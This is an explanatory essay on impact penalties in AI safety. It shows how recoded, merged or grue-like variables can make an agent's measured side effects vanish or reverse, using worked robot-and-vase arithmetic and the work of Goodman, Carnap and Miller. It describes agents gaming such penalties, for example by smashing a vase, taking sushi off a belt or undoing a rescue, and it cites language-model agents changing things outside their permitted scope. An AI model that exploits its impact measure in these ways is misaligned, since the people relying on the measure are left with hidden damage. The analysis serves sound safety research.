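# Gerrymandered and grue-like variables as a problem for measuring an agent's impact

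## What an impact penalty measures, and how the choice of variables can hide a change

An impact penalty is a term in an artificial agent's objective that lowers its score in proportion to how much it changes the world. AI safety researchers devised it to limit side effects, the damage an agent does while pursuing its goal because nobody thought to forbid it. An agent with such a penalty is called a low-impact agent. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of an agent told to paint all cars pink. A low-impact agent should do this without, for example, releasing nanomachines that keep copying themselves after all the cars are painted.

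To compute the penalty, the agent needs a description of the world made up of variables. A variable is a function that assigns a value to each possible state of the world, such as "yes" or "no" for whether a vase is intact. The set of variables is called an ontology. Most ontologies that people would write down look sensible, but it is logically possible to define a variable artificially, so that unlike things share a value or like things do not. Such a variable is called gerrymandered, after electoral districts whose borders are drawn to fix the result. With some choices of gerrymandered variables, the world has the same values before and after a disaster, so the disaster counts as no change. Some gerrymandered variables are also grue-like, which means that the ordinary property they match depends on the time or circumstances. The name comes from "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's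 word for a property that matches green before a certain date and blue afterwards.

### The robot and the vase

In the standard example, a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. Amodei, Olah and colleagues pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that if the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because the straight line is quickest. The designer could penalise breaking vases, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such accident in advance. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered penalising "change to the environment" in general. They expected this to help because people have already arranged the room more or less as they like it, so a random disruption will more often make it worse than better.

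Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), wrote the objective as a subtraction. After each action the agent receives

r(s, a) − β · d(s′, b)

where r is the task reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, b is the baseline (the situation to compare it with), d is a measure of how far apart the two are, and β is a weight. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), found that most proposals in the literature fit this pattern.

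A suitable weight β prevents needless damage while allowing damage that the task requires. Suppose the straight path earns 10, the detour round the vase earns 9, and breaking the vase puts the room at a distance d of 1 from the baseline. The straight path is then worth 10 − β, so the robot takes the detour at any weight above 1. Suppose making an omelette also earns 10, and the broken eggs also count as a distance of 1. The omelette is then worth making at any weight below 10, so a weight of 3 protects the vase and still lets the robot make the omelette. This assumes that d is 1 for a broken vase. If d is 0, the straight path is worth 10 at every weight, so changing β cannot protect the vase.

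Recent work continues this pattern. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi built an agent's objective from five weighted terms and placed low impact fourth, just above the task itself. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes work on side effects in terms of a baseline, often the agent doing nothing, and a penalty for departing from it.

There are two main choices of baseline. The starting-state baseline is the room as it was when the robot began. The inaction baseline is the room as it would be now if the robot had done nothing. If nothing else in the room moves, the two are the same. The vase was whole at the start and would still be whole if the robot had done nothing, so a broken vase counts as a change under either baseline.

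The starting-state and inaction baselines give different results when something other than the agent changes the world. If a child carries the vase off to the kitchen, the starting-state baseline penalizes the robot, which gives the robot a reason to stop the child. Krakovna and colleagues showed this kind of interference in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. With the starting-state baseline and two of the three distance measures they tried, the agent took the sushi off the belt, although this did not help with its task. The inaction baseline fixed this but caused a different problem. When they rewarded an agent for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have smashed it, several versions of the penalty led the agent to collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done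 nothing. They avoided this by comparing each step with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Doing nothing can still be a poor standard of safety, since, as Lindner and colleagues observed, an agent driving a car on a highway would crash if it did nothing.

### Constant or constantly changing

Whichever baseline the designer picks, the distance between the actual state and the baseline state is undefined until someone describes both. Amodei and colleagues noted that the choice of representation could determine whether a spinning fan counts as a constant environment or a constantly changing one.

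The fan's state changes many times a second if we describe it by the angle of one marked blade, but not at all if we describe it by the fan's speed. Under the starting-state baseline and the angle description, a robot that leaves the fan alone receives a penalty almost all the time, while a robot that jams the fan with the marked blade exactly where it began receives none. Under the speed description, the robot that jams the fan receives a penalty and the one that leaves it alone does not.

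The inaction baseline helps, because the fan keeps turning in the comparison too, but it does not solve the problem. Suppose the robot brushes past the fan and leaves it permanently a quarter-turn behind, so that the marked blade is always 90 degrees from its baseline position. If the robot instead stops the fan, the angle between the blade and its baseline position varies from 0 to 180 degrees and averages 90. A penalty based on this angle is therefore the same, on average, for a harmless nudge as for stopping the fan.

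The right variable for a turning object depends on what people want from it. For a fan it is speed, because people want the breeze. The steady turning of a clock hand is physically alike, but there the angle matters, because a clock that runs at the right speed and shows the wrong time is no use.

### Arbital's worry and Arbital's hope

In Arbital's general description, we divide the universe into variables, each with a value, and want the agent not to disturb the ones whose disturbance would be bad. According to the entry, identifying those variables requires value judgments. The answer is complicated and fragile, and the facts alone don't determine where to draw the boundaries of the concepts, so even complete knowledge of physics would not be enough without knowledge of what humans want.

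The entry also raises the hope that an agent might not need to know which variables matter, if it tries to perturb fewer variables overall. "Have fewer side effects" might have a simple core that a manageable amount of training could teach, whereas a catalogue of bad effects has no such core. A catalogue also fails dangerously, because it omits things the agent only later becomes able to affect.

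The Arbital entry goes on to show that the obvious versions of the idea work badly. One version counts the variables that an action affects. But every action eventually affects everything, since even a twitch of the thumb minutely shifts the gravitational pull on atoms across the galaxy. All actions then carry the same maximum penalty, so the penalty doesn't influence which one the agent chooses. An agent with a crude model of the world, in which few things connect, might behave well for a long time and lose its restraint when it adopts a more accurate one. Another version adds up how far each atom moves, compared with the agent's doing nothing. That sum falls to zero if the agent revises its physics so that its model contains quarks but no atoms. The penalty would need a distance that gives sensible answers in any way of modelling the world, and Arbital supposes such a distance only for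 the sake of argument.

The phrase "fewer variables" is also a problem because the count depends on the ontology. In 1987 the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a similar objection to the assumption in logic-based AI that most things stay as they are when somebody acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* retells the argument. Suppose every particle counts as a "fridgeon" while Fodor's fridge is running, and none does while it is off. Turning on the fridge then changes a property of every particle in the universe. Fodor concluded that "most things don't change" holds only given the right choice of objects and predicates, and he asked what principle could exclude fridgeons. An agent whose impact penalty counted fridgeons would treat turning on the fridge as an astronomically large event, and breaking a vase or even destroying a city would seem negligible by comparison.

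### Recoding, merging and splitting

Bad variables arise in several ways, and a measure that withstands one may fail under another.

Recoding replaces variables with others that carry exactly the same information. For example, one calendar might store a meeting's start and end times, while another stores its start time and length. Moving the meeting from ten o'clock to two changes both variables in the first calendar but only one in the second. Describing particles as Fodor's fridgeons is also a recoding, because it repeats a single fact, that the fridge is on, for every particle.

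Merging gives different states the same value, often by joining them with "or", and so loses information. For example, the variable "vase intact or swept up" is true while the vase stands on the floor, and true again once the robot has smashed it and cleared away the pieces. Only the time with shards on the carpet counts as a change, which gives the robot a reason to clean up quickly. A merged variable can also look ordinary. In an example from Arbital, an agent cures cancer and then, to keep its impact low, keeps the annual number of deaths the same. "Deaths per year" is a respectable statistic, but it has the same value whether cancer or the agent kills a million people.

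Some merging of different worlds is still unavoidable. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately grouped together all worlds that share the same values on a long list of chosen variables. Without this grouping, no world that contains the AI would match any world that lacks it, and the comparison would be useless. The designer of an impact measure therefore has to specify which differences to ignore, rather than forbid merging altogether.

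Splitting divides one state into many by adding irrelevant detail. If a cupboard door is described as open or shut, recording the angle of the hinge to the nearest degree turns "open" into ninety states or more. This matters for any measure that averages over states, such as relative reachability, which is based on which states an agent could still bring about. If the vase is either whole or broken and can't be repaired, smashing it puts half of the possible states out of the robot's reach. But if "broken" is divided into 99 arrangements of the shards, all of which the robot can still produce by pushing them around, the same act removes only one state in a hundred, and the penalty is fifty times smaller.

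Recoding, splitting and merging variables differ somewhat from the more familiar problem of omitting one. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) quotes Stuart Russell as saying that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values. In principle, adding the missing variables fixes an omission. After a recoding, every fact about the vase can still be computed from the description, yet the distance can be wrong. Splitting also leaves nothing out. Merging is closer to omission, and omitting a variable is the extreme case, because it merges all the states that differ only in that variable. But a merged variable can include the vase and respond correctly to most of what might happen to it, while giving the same value to the two states that need to be told apart.

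### What could rule the bad variables out

In some settings designers can choose the variables themselves. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects in language-model agents that handle email, calendars and support tickets, by giving each task a list of the objects and fields the agent may alter. Across 2,211 runs, 15.2% included a change outside the list. What counts as a change is fairly clear here, because office software is already divided into messages, events and fields. A physical room has no such ready-made divisions. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a penalty that used no predefined features, arguing that such features demand a lot of human input and are unlikely to scale to more complex environments. Designers can also give the instruction in words. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects its models to fill in details on their own "while carefully controlling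 real-world side effects", so the trained model has to decide what counts as a side effect. Even when a designer does choose the features, the choice may not last. Lindner and colleagues noted that an advanced system might predict better by changing its own features, and the designer would then no longer control how fine they are.

Naiff and Goel conclude in *Low-impact agency* (2023) that a measure of impact has to draw on what people care about, because nothing else rules out the bad variables. They repeat Stuart Armstrong's argument about an AI whose actions tip the Earth very slightly off balance, enough to shift the orbits of the planets noticeably within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being is trivial in comparison. The argument shows that displaced mass is a poor measure of impact, even though it is about as natural a variable as physics offers,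 but it does not show that every other value-free choice would fail in the same way.

Naiff and Goel add that, even if they are right, learning what people count as a large change may be easier than learning what people want, because there is more agreement about it. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Having to learn this would still make an impact penalty less attractive, since its appeal was that it might work where the attempt to teach a machine human values had failed. A penalty that needs some of those values to pick its variables can fail when that attempt fails.

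## Goodman's grue: a variable that stays constant while a vase breaks

The problem of artificial variables predates impact penalties. It first came up in the study of induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Goodman (1946), in *A Query on Confirmation*, imagined someone who draws one marble a day from a bowl for 99 days, ending on VE Day, the end of the Second World War in Europe. Every marble is red, so we expect the next one to be red. Goodman then defined a predicate, S, which applies to a marble if it is drawn by VE Day and is red, or is drawn later and is not red. All 99 marbles are also S. If 99 red marbles support the prediction that the hundredth will be red, then 99 S marbles seem to support the prediction that it will be S, and therefore not red. Nobody expects that, but the theories of confirmation that Carl Hempel, Rudolf Carnap and others had just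 published gave both predictions the same support.

In another of Goodman's cases, the support for a prediction depends on how we group the evidence. A machine tosses up one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. After 96 tosses, we predict that the next three balls will be non-red, non-red and red. If we treat each toss as a separate object, two thirds of the objects so far have been non-red, and the support for the prediction is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 15%. If we treat each run of three tosses as one object, all 32 objects so far have had the predicted pattern, and the support is 100%. Goodman added that recording every detail would not help, because a description that included the date of each toss could never apply to a later toss.

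The word "grue" comes from Goodman's 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so it is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after t. David Hume had asked what justifies any inference from the past to the future. Goodman accepted that nothing does, and asked why we still make the inference with "green" and not with "grue". This is the new riddle of induction. Goodman called a predicate projectible if we can properly extend it from observed cases to others.

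An emerald doesn't have to change colour to be grue in this sense. A stone first dug up after t is grue if it was blue all along. In a simpler version, a thing is grue whenever it is green before t or blue afterwards, and Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, notes that the core of the riddle is the same. None of this literature is about impact penalties, but the simpler version is easy to apply to them because a penalty also compares how things are at particular times.

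### A grue-like vase

Let v be 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it is broken. Let G equal v before noon today and 1 − v from noon on. G is then 1 if the vase is intact in the morning or broken in the afternoon.

As before, the robot with the box earns 10 points for the straight path and 9 for the detour, and the penalty weight is 3. It starts at 11 a.m. and would reach the vase at noon. With the ordinary variable v, the penalty makes it take the detour.

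Suppose we measure distance in G, using the starting-state baseline. At eleven the vase is intact and G is 1. If the robot takes the straight path and breaks the vase at noon, G is still 1 afterwards, so the distance is 0 and the path is worth 10. If the robot takes the detour, the vase is intact in the afternoon and G drops to 0, so the distance is 1 and the detour is worth 9 − 3 = 6. Without a penalty the robot would prefer the straight path by 1 point, and with the penalty it prefers it by 4. In general the gap is 1 + β, so a designer who notices the breakage and raises the weight β strengthens the robot's preference for breaking the vase. The robot will even break a vase that isn't in its way. If the vase stands in a corner and driving over to smash it takes 2 points off the 10, smashing it is worth 8, while leaving it alone is worth 10 − 3 = 7.

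Before noon, a penalty based on G is identical to one based on v. A designer who tested the robot only in the morning would find that the penalty protects the vase. If the robot receives the penalty at every step, it also has a reason to wait, because by breaking the vase at noon instead of half past eleven it avoids half an hour of penalties and receives none.

Under the inaction baseline, G stops working as a disguise. The comparison is now between two states at the same moment. At one o'clock the robot has broken the vase, so G is 1. Had the robot done nothing, the vase would be intact at one o'clock and G would be 0. The distance is 1, as it should be. If v is the actual state of the vase and v′ its state in the baseline, then from noon on

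|(1 − v) − (1 − v′)| = |v − v′|

and the switch at noon cancels out. The same holds for a variable that switches every hour, or at random times, as long as it switches in the actual world and the baseline together. It also holds for the version of Krakovna and colleagues that compares each step with skipping only the latest action, since that comparison is between simultaneous states too. The starting-state baseline fails because it compares a value read under the morning's rule with a value read under the afternoon's.

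### Intact, or broken by the agent

A different variable does make the inaction baseline miss the broken vase. Let D be 1 if the vase is intact or the robot has broken it, and 0 if anything else has broken it. D is 1 if the robot smashes the vase, and it is also 1 if the robot does nothing, because the vase then stays intact. The distance is therefore 0 at every time of day, under either baseline.

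| Variable | Baseline | Distance if the robot breaks the vase at noon | Distance if it leaves the vase alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| v (intact or broken) | starting state | 1 | 0 |
| v (intact or broken) | inaction | 1 | 0 |
| G (switches at noon) | starting state | 0 | 1 |
| G (switches at noon) | inaction | 1 | 0 |
| D (intact, or broken by the agent) | starting state | 0 | 0 |
| D (intact, or broken by the agent) | inaction | 0 | 0 |

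With D, the robot acts as if there were no penalty and takes the straight path for the extra point. It has no incentive to break the vase for its own sake. The exception is when a cat is about to knock the vase over. D will then fall to 0, and the robot will receive a penalty under the starting-state baseline, unless it catches the vase or smashes it before the cat gets there.

D succeeds where G fails because D merges states. At any given moment, G is a recoding, so anyone who knows the time can work out from G whether the vase is intact. Different states therefore have different descriptions, and any sensible distance between different descriptions is greater than zero. Recoding can change the size of that distance but cannot make it zero. D gives the same value to an intact vase and to one that the robot has smashed, so no formula for d can distinguish them.

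A grue-like variable can do the same if its switch depends on something other than the time. Let H equal v if the robot has never touched the vase, and 1 − v if it has. An untouched, intact vase gives H = 1, and so does a vase that the robot has touched and broken. The switch no longer cancels, because the actual world and the baseline fall on opposite sides of it. H therefore merges the two states, just as D does, unless the ontology also has a variable for whether the robot has touched the vase. In that case the two variables together are a recoding, and the change shows up in the variable for touching.

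### Purely qualitative predicates

Carnap answered the marble example in 1947 by sorting predicates into three kinds. A purely qualitative predicate, such as "red", mentions no particular time, place or object. A purely positional one, such as "is in position 23", describes only where something is. A mixed predicate combines the two. Carnap held that purely qualitative predicates are projectible and purely positional ones are not, and was inclined to exclude mixed ones as well. Goodman's S is mixed because its definition mentions VE Day, and G is mixed because its definition mentions noon on a particular day.

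Goodman's answer was that this depends on which words we start with. A thing is "bleen" if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. English speakers need to mention t to define "grue" and "bleen". But someone who grew up using "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention t to define "green", because a thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no feature of grammar or meaning can separate the two vocabularies, since they mirror each other exactly. Similarly, someone who starts from G needs to mention noon to define "intact", which means that G is 1 before noon and 0 from noon on.

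Carnap had tried to block this move by requiring that the basic predicates stand for simple properties, ones that cannot be analysed. S would not count as simple even in a language that had a single word for it. Goodman could make no sense of absolute simplicity. He compared asking whether a property is analysable to asking whether a body is moving, which has no answer until we say relative to what. In 1948 Carnap admitted to "a rather uneasy feeling" about the idea and hoped to do without it. David Lewis later argued for a similar idea, that some properties are natural whatever language anyone speaks.

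If Carnap was right and "intact" is more basic than G, the test excludes G. It also excludes D as worded, if "the agent" names a particular robot. But we can reword D without a name, for example as "intact, or broken by a wheeled machine". If the robot is the only wheeled machine in the house, nothing else changes. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, point out that joining two qualitative predicates with "or" gives another qualitative predicate. They use this to build qualitative predicates that are as bad as grue. One such predicate uses "or" to join descriptions of every emerald in a sample, each so detailed that no other stone fits it, and then adds "or is blue". Everything in the sample satisfies this predicate, but a stone outside the sample satisfies it only if it is blue. For the vase, "intact, or in pieces of exactly these shapes" can likewise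 list the fragments that the robot will leave.

The test also excludes too much. Thorn and Schurz point out that "born in France" mentions a particular place, although we can estimate from a random sample what share of a group was born there. An impact penalty should protect many things whose descriptions also mention particulars. For example, "The key is in the drawer where Anna left it" mentions a person, a drawer and an earlier time, and a robot that moves the key may cause real trouble.

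### Predicting with a variable and measuring impact with it

Other replies to Goodman start from how the observer gets the evidence. Frank Jackson proposed in 1975 that a property is projectible only if the things in the sample would still have had it if they had not been sampled. Grue fails this test because an emerald examined before t and found to be green would still have been green if nobody had examined it, and so would not have been grue.

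The inaction baseline has much the same form, since it tests whether the vase would have had the same value if the robot had not acted. D passes because its value for the vase is 1 whether or not the robot acts. This independence is useful in induction, where the observer wants properties that observation does not affect, but it is a problem for an impact penalty, which needs variables that respond to what the agent does.

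Thorn and Schurz show that when a sample is random and being in it does not affect what the objects are like, induction is reliable with green-like properties and unreliable with grue-like ones. They do not try to exclude gerrymandered properties in general, and their account allows induction with many of them, including D. If we inspect 100 vases at random from a large city and D is 1 for 95 of them, we can reasonably infer that D is 1 for about 95% of the vases in the city, even though D is useless for protecting them.

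Later observations will never correct a person who makes the mistake of measuring impact with D, because "intact, or broken by the agent" is still true after the robot smashes the vase. By contrast, a person who bets that all emeralds are grue will lose the bet soon after t, when the next emerald turns out to be green.

### Entrenchment

Goodman's own solution was to favor predicates that people have often used in past predictions. They have used "green" in a great many predictions, both successful and unsuccessful, and have hardly ever used "grue", so he called "green" better entrenched. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well and conflict, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other. Predicates that apply to the same things as "green" are equally entrenched, including its French translation, "vert". A new predicate can also inherit some entrenchment from an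 older one it derives from.

A designer who ranked variables by entrenchment would get the right answer for both G and D. People have long described vases as intact or broken, and nobody used G or D before they appeared in philosophers' examples. Rewording D as "intact, or broken by a wheeled machine" improves its standing under Carnap's test but not under entrenchment, because the new wording has no history of use either.

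However, the ranking comes entirely from what people have done. In a community that had always spoken of grue and bleen, "grue" would be the entrenched word. Goodman accepted this relativity, and it is not a problem for a designer who wants a robot to use the variables that people use. But the designer has to teach the robot a good deal about people, which weakens the hope that an impact penalty could work without such teaching. Still, a record of how people have described things is probably easier to supply than a full account of what they value. Such a record also gives little guidance on matters that nobody has had to describe before, and Arbital's objection to lists of bad effects was that they omit things an agent only later becomes able to affect.

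Even some entrenched variables are disjunctive. In a shop's stocktaking, an item is "accounted for" if it is on the shelf or if the staff have written it off as a breakage. Shopkeepers have long used this variable, with good reason. But a robot penalized only for changes in whether the stock was accounted for could break everything in the shop without penalty, as long as it wrote each item off.

### The shortest description

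The obvious objection to grue, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), is that it is needlessly complicated. He gives Goodman's reply that what is complicated depends on the language. "All emeralds are green" is the shorter hypothesis in English, but in a language with only "grue" and "bleen" it becomes "all emeralds are grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards", which is longer than "all emeralds are grue".

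A theorem limits how much the language can matter. Let K_P(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x in the programming language P, and K_Q(x) the same for the language Q. If both languages are general enough to run any program, there is a constant c such that

|K_P(x) − K_Q(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. For "grue" and "green" this program is short, because a speaker can define "green" once and then use the word. Aaronson therefore regards grue as a "small-n effect", which matters less as the things to be learned become more complicated. He grants that the choice of words could still affect a prediction about emeralds.

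Choosing between v, G and D is a small problem of this kind. Suppose v's definition is 50 bits shorter than G's in one language, and c is 1,000 bits for a second language. The theorem then allows G's definition to be shorter in the second. The designer has to pick a language first to get a definite answer, and that is much the same problem as picking an ontology.

Even in a fixed language, a switch can take few words to describe. In *Law without law* (2017), the physicist Markus Müller compares two tests of an observer's data. One asks whether the last bit is 1. The other, a grue-like test, gives the same answer until the data reach a length of N bits and the opposite answer after that. In Müller's theory, the observer should expect fewer exceptions to a rule that has held so far if the test behind it has a short description. The grue-like test has a longer description because it has to specify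 N, and Müller chooses an N that is hard to describe. But "noon" is easy to describe, so G needs only enough extra length to say "reverse this from noon on", and D needs only a few extra words.

Preferring short descriptions can also favour merging. A scientific hypothesis has to fit the data, which rules out short, empty ones, but a variable does not have to fit anything. The shortest variable has the same value in every state of the world, so by that measure no action has any impact.

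Scorzato argues that length alone is a bad guide, because anyone can define a symbol Ξ so that Ξ = 0 sums up an entire theory, and then claim to have a theory with one short assumption. Scorzato therefore counts what a theory treats as directly measurable as part of its assumptions. A direct measurement gives a value with a single unbroken range of error. A thermometer may read 20 ± 1 degrees, but never "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Suppose someone measures the colour of a newly found emerald very close to the time t, with a clock that may be slightly off. The result has one range of error, around green. The same result splits into two ranges in terms of grue and bleen, because the stone is grue if it is not yet t and bleen if it is. People can therefore work out whether something is grue from its colour and the time, but they cannot measure it directly. A theory in terms of grue has to be longer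 or less accurate, even if grue and bleen are the only words in the language. According to Scorzato, a gadget that lights up for grue things does not solve this problem unless it is less precise or works by new laws of physics, which the theory would have to include.

In the vase example, this is a reason to prefer "intact" to both artificial variables. If a camera shows a whole vase at about noon, we can determine v but not G. If it shows shards on the carpet, we can determine v but not D, because the shards do not show who broke the vase. Scorzato makes a similar point about emeralds, that long after t nobody can tell whether a green stone is grue unless someone recorded when it was first seen.

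But merged variables can also be easy to measure. "Vase intact or swept up" means roughly the same as "the floor is clean", which the camera can check directly. "Clean" mentions no time or particular object, people have used the word for centuries, and it is about as short as "intact".

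## Miller's weather example: counting changed variables gives opposite answers in two equivalent languages

Recoding can change how much a broken vase counts, though it cannot remove the breakage from the description. This matters because a penalty compares amounts of change. In 1974 the philosopher David Miller described two languages that express exactly the same information, but in which counting changed variables ranks the same two changes in opposite order. Miller was writing about how close a scientific theory is to the truth, but the same arithmetic applies to how close a room is to its baseline.

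### Hot, rainy and windy

Some false theories seem closer to the truth than others. Someone who thinks the solar system has nine planets is nearer the truth than someone who thinks it has nine billion. Karl Popper tried to define this closeness by comparing the true and false statements that follow from each theory. Miller and the logician Pavel Tichý independently proved in 1974 that, by Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Truthlikeness*, 2001).

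Tichý proposed counting mistakes instead. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of "cold, rainy and windy" has one mistake and "cold, dry and still" has three, so the first is closer to the truth.

Miller answered by describing the same weather in other words. Weather is Minnesotan if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and Arizonan if it is both hot and windy or neither. We can say anything with "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" that we can say with "hot", "rainy" and "windy". Hot, rainy and windy weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. If it turns cold, dry and windless, it remains Minnesotan because it is neither hot nor rainy, and Arizonan because it is neither hot nor windy. If it turns cold but stays rainy and windy, it is no longer Minnesotan or Arizonan.

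| Change from hot, rainy and windy weather | Changes among hot, rainy, windy | Changes among hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| To cold, rainy and windy | 1 | 3 |
| To cold, dry and still | 3 | 1 |

The other five possible changes from that weather count the same in both languages.

"Rainy" can be defined from "hot" and "Minnesotan", just as "Minnesotan" can be defined from "hot" and "rainy". Weather is rainy if and only if "hot" and "Minnesotan" are both true of it or both false, so someone who grew up with Miller's words would regard "rainy" as the artificial compound. "Green" and "grue" are symmetric in the same way, but the definitions of Miller's words don't refer to a date, place or object. Carnap's test, which admits only purely qualitative predicates, therefore gives no reason to exclude his words.

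Miller concluded that counting mistakes cannot measure closeness to the truth. Whether a theory is true does not depend on the language we state it in, and Miller held that its closeness to the truth should not either.

### Three broken things or one

Suppose the robot with the box has to pass a shelf that holds a vase, a mirror and a lamp. The straight path earns 10 but topples the shelf and breaks all three. A detour earns 9 and breaks only the vase. No route spares the vase. If each object has its own variable and the penalty weight is 3, the straight path scores 10 − 9 = 1 and the detour scores 9 − 3 = 6, so the robot takes the detour.

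The second language keeps the variable for the vase but replaces the other two with "the mirror matches the vase" and "the lamp matches the vase", where two things match if both are intact or both are broken. The straight path breaks all three objects, so they still match. Only the vase variable changes, and the path is worth 10 − 3 = 7. The detour breaks only the vase, which changes all three variables, so it is worth 9 − 9 = 0. With a weight of β per changed variable, the straight path is ahead by 1 + 2β, so raising the weight strengthens the robot's preference for toppling the shelf. Giving each variable its own weight does not help, because the penalty for the straight path is then the weight of the vase variable, and the penalty for the detour is that weight plus the other two.

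The inaction baseline solved the problem with the vase variable that switched at noon, but it does not help here. "The mirror matches the vase" differs between two states exactly when one of the two objects differs between them and the other does not. This holds for any two states, including the actual state and the baseline.

Comparing each action with skipping only that action gives the same result when a single action does all the damage, but it does better if the robot breaks the three things one at a time. The penalty is then 3 for the vase and 1 each for the mirror and the lamp. The total is 5, compared with 3 for the detour. With the ordinary variables, the total would be three times the detour's penalty.

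Sensible variables can conflict in the same way as contrived ones like "matches the vase". In the earlier example, moving the meeting by four hours changes two entries in the start-and-end calendar but only one in the start-and-length calendar. Starting the meeting ten minutes early and ending it on time changes one entry in the first calendar and two in the second. An office assistant that minimizes changed entries would therefore prefer the ten-minute change with the start-and-end calendar and the four-hour move with the start-and-length calendar. Causal modellers have similar trouble with variables that are sums and differences of other variables.

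The disagreement can be larger with more variables. Raclavský points out in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude* that suitable definitions can put any false theory as far from the truth as possible. To make a change count as larger, we can pick one variable it affects and replace every variable it leaves alone with "has the same value as the picked one". The replaced variables then change too. To make a change count as smaller, we can apply the same replacement to the other variables it affects, so that only the picked one still changes. With a thousand variables, a single recoding can make a change in one of them count as 1,000 and a change in all of them count as 1.

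Two variables are enough for the count to give opposite answers in two equivalent languages. Logicians call the number of variables on which two states differ the Hamming distance, and they use it, for example, to measure how far penguins are from typical birds. *Defeasible inheritance systems and reactive diagrams* (2008) uses it this way but warns that it is not robust when someone redefines the language.

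### A distance that favours no language

Apart from a choice of scale, only one distance gives the same answer in every language, and it is useless to a designer who wants something better than a simple count.

Three yes-or-no variables give eight states, each with its own description. A recoding permutes the descriptions among the states, and there are 8! = 40,320 possible permutations. A distance d that favours no language must stay the same under all of them, so if a permutation sends state a to a′ and state b to b′, then d(a, b) = d(a′, b′).

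For any two different states a and b, and any two different states c and e, some permutation sends a to c and b to e. The remaining states can be paired off in any way, because equally many are left on each side. The permutation must preserve distance, so d(a, b) = d(c, e). Since this holds for any choice of pairs, all different states are equally far apart. The proof works for any finite number of states.

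Mathematicians call this the discrete metric. It satisfies the formal rules for a distance, including the rules that the distance from a to b is the same as from b to a and that a route through a third point is never shorter than the direct one. But *Distance and Dissimilarity* (2018) describes it as an extreme case that would hardly capture what people mean when they compare dissimilarity to distance. It would also be a very poor penalty for a robot, because it is zero if nothing changes and otherwise always the same. The robot has to change something to move the box, so breaking the vase on the way adds nothing to the penalty.

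Agreement among languages with definitions like Miller's is enough to produce this result, without requiring agreement among all 40,320. Such definitions can reduce any change to a change in one variable. If we also reorder the variables and swap "yes" and "no" where necessary, then for any two different states we can find a language that describes one as "yes, yes, yes" and the other as "no, yes, yes". A distance that depends only on the descriptions and agrees across these languages must therefore be the same for every pair of different states.

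Translation is slightly more restricted in languages that apply the same predicates to many objects. Each new predicate is a formula made from the old ones, so two marbles that are alike in every old predicate are also alike in every new one. No translation can therefore turn a bowl of identical marbles into a mixed one. Paris and Vencovska (2017), in *Translation Invariance and Miller's Weather Example*, worked out exactly which permutations translations can produce, both for predicates of single objects and for relations between objects. Because of this restriction, a neutral distance can take account of how many kinds of object there are. This helps little with measuring damage, since a room where everything is broken is as uniform as one where everything is intact.

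### The ugly duckling

Satosi Watanabe, a pioneer of pattern recognition, proved that counting every possible variable also fails as a way to avoid choosing between them.

A yes-or-no variable is defined by the set of states in which it is true, so with n states there are 2ⁿ possible variables. If a and b are two different states, a variable that is true in a and false in b can have either value in each of the other n − 2 states, which gives 2ⁿ⁻² such variables. By the same reasoning, another 2ⁿ⁻² variables are false in a and true in b. Any two different states therefore differ in 2ⁿ⁻¹ variables, exactly half of the total.

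For the weather, this means 8 states and 256 variables. Any change in the weather alters 128 of them, whether only the heat changes or the rain and wind change too. Watanabe called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because by this count an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe treated the duckling and Goodman's grue emerald as examples of the same kind of relativity and proved a general theorem to cover both.

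The number of possible variables grows very quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 states, and the number of yes-or-no variables on those states has 309 digits. The pattern recognition website 37steps points out that anyone who works with just the original ten is biased towards them, so somebody has to have a good idea of which features to choose.

In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson tests several general rules for shortening the list of properties. In the full list, any two different things share a third of the properties that at least one of them has. Removing properties that nothing has doesn't change this fraction. Keeping only the most specific properties, which are complete descriptions, reduces it to zero for every pair. In the weather example, any change would then make one complete description false and another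 true, so all changes would again be equal. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted properties formed with "and" but rejected those formed with "or" or "not". Blumson argues that this rule also implies that no two different things share a property.

Blumson concludes that properties need to be weighted by how natural or important they are. Each of Miller's languages amounts to such a weighting, giving 1 to three of the 256 variables and 0 to the other 253. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one weighting to another.

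### Are the two languages equivalent?

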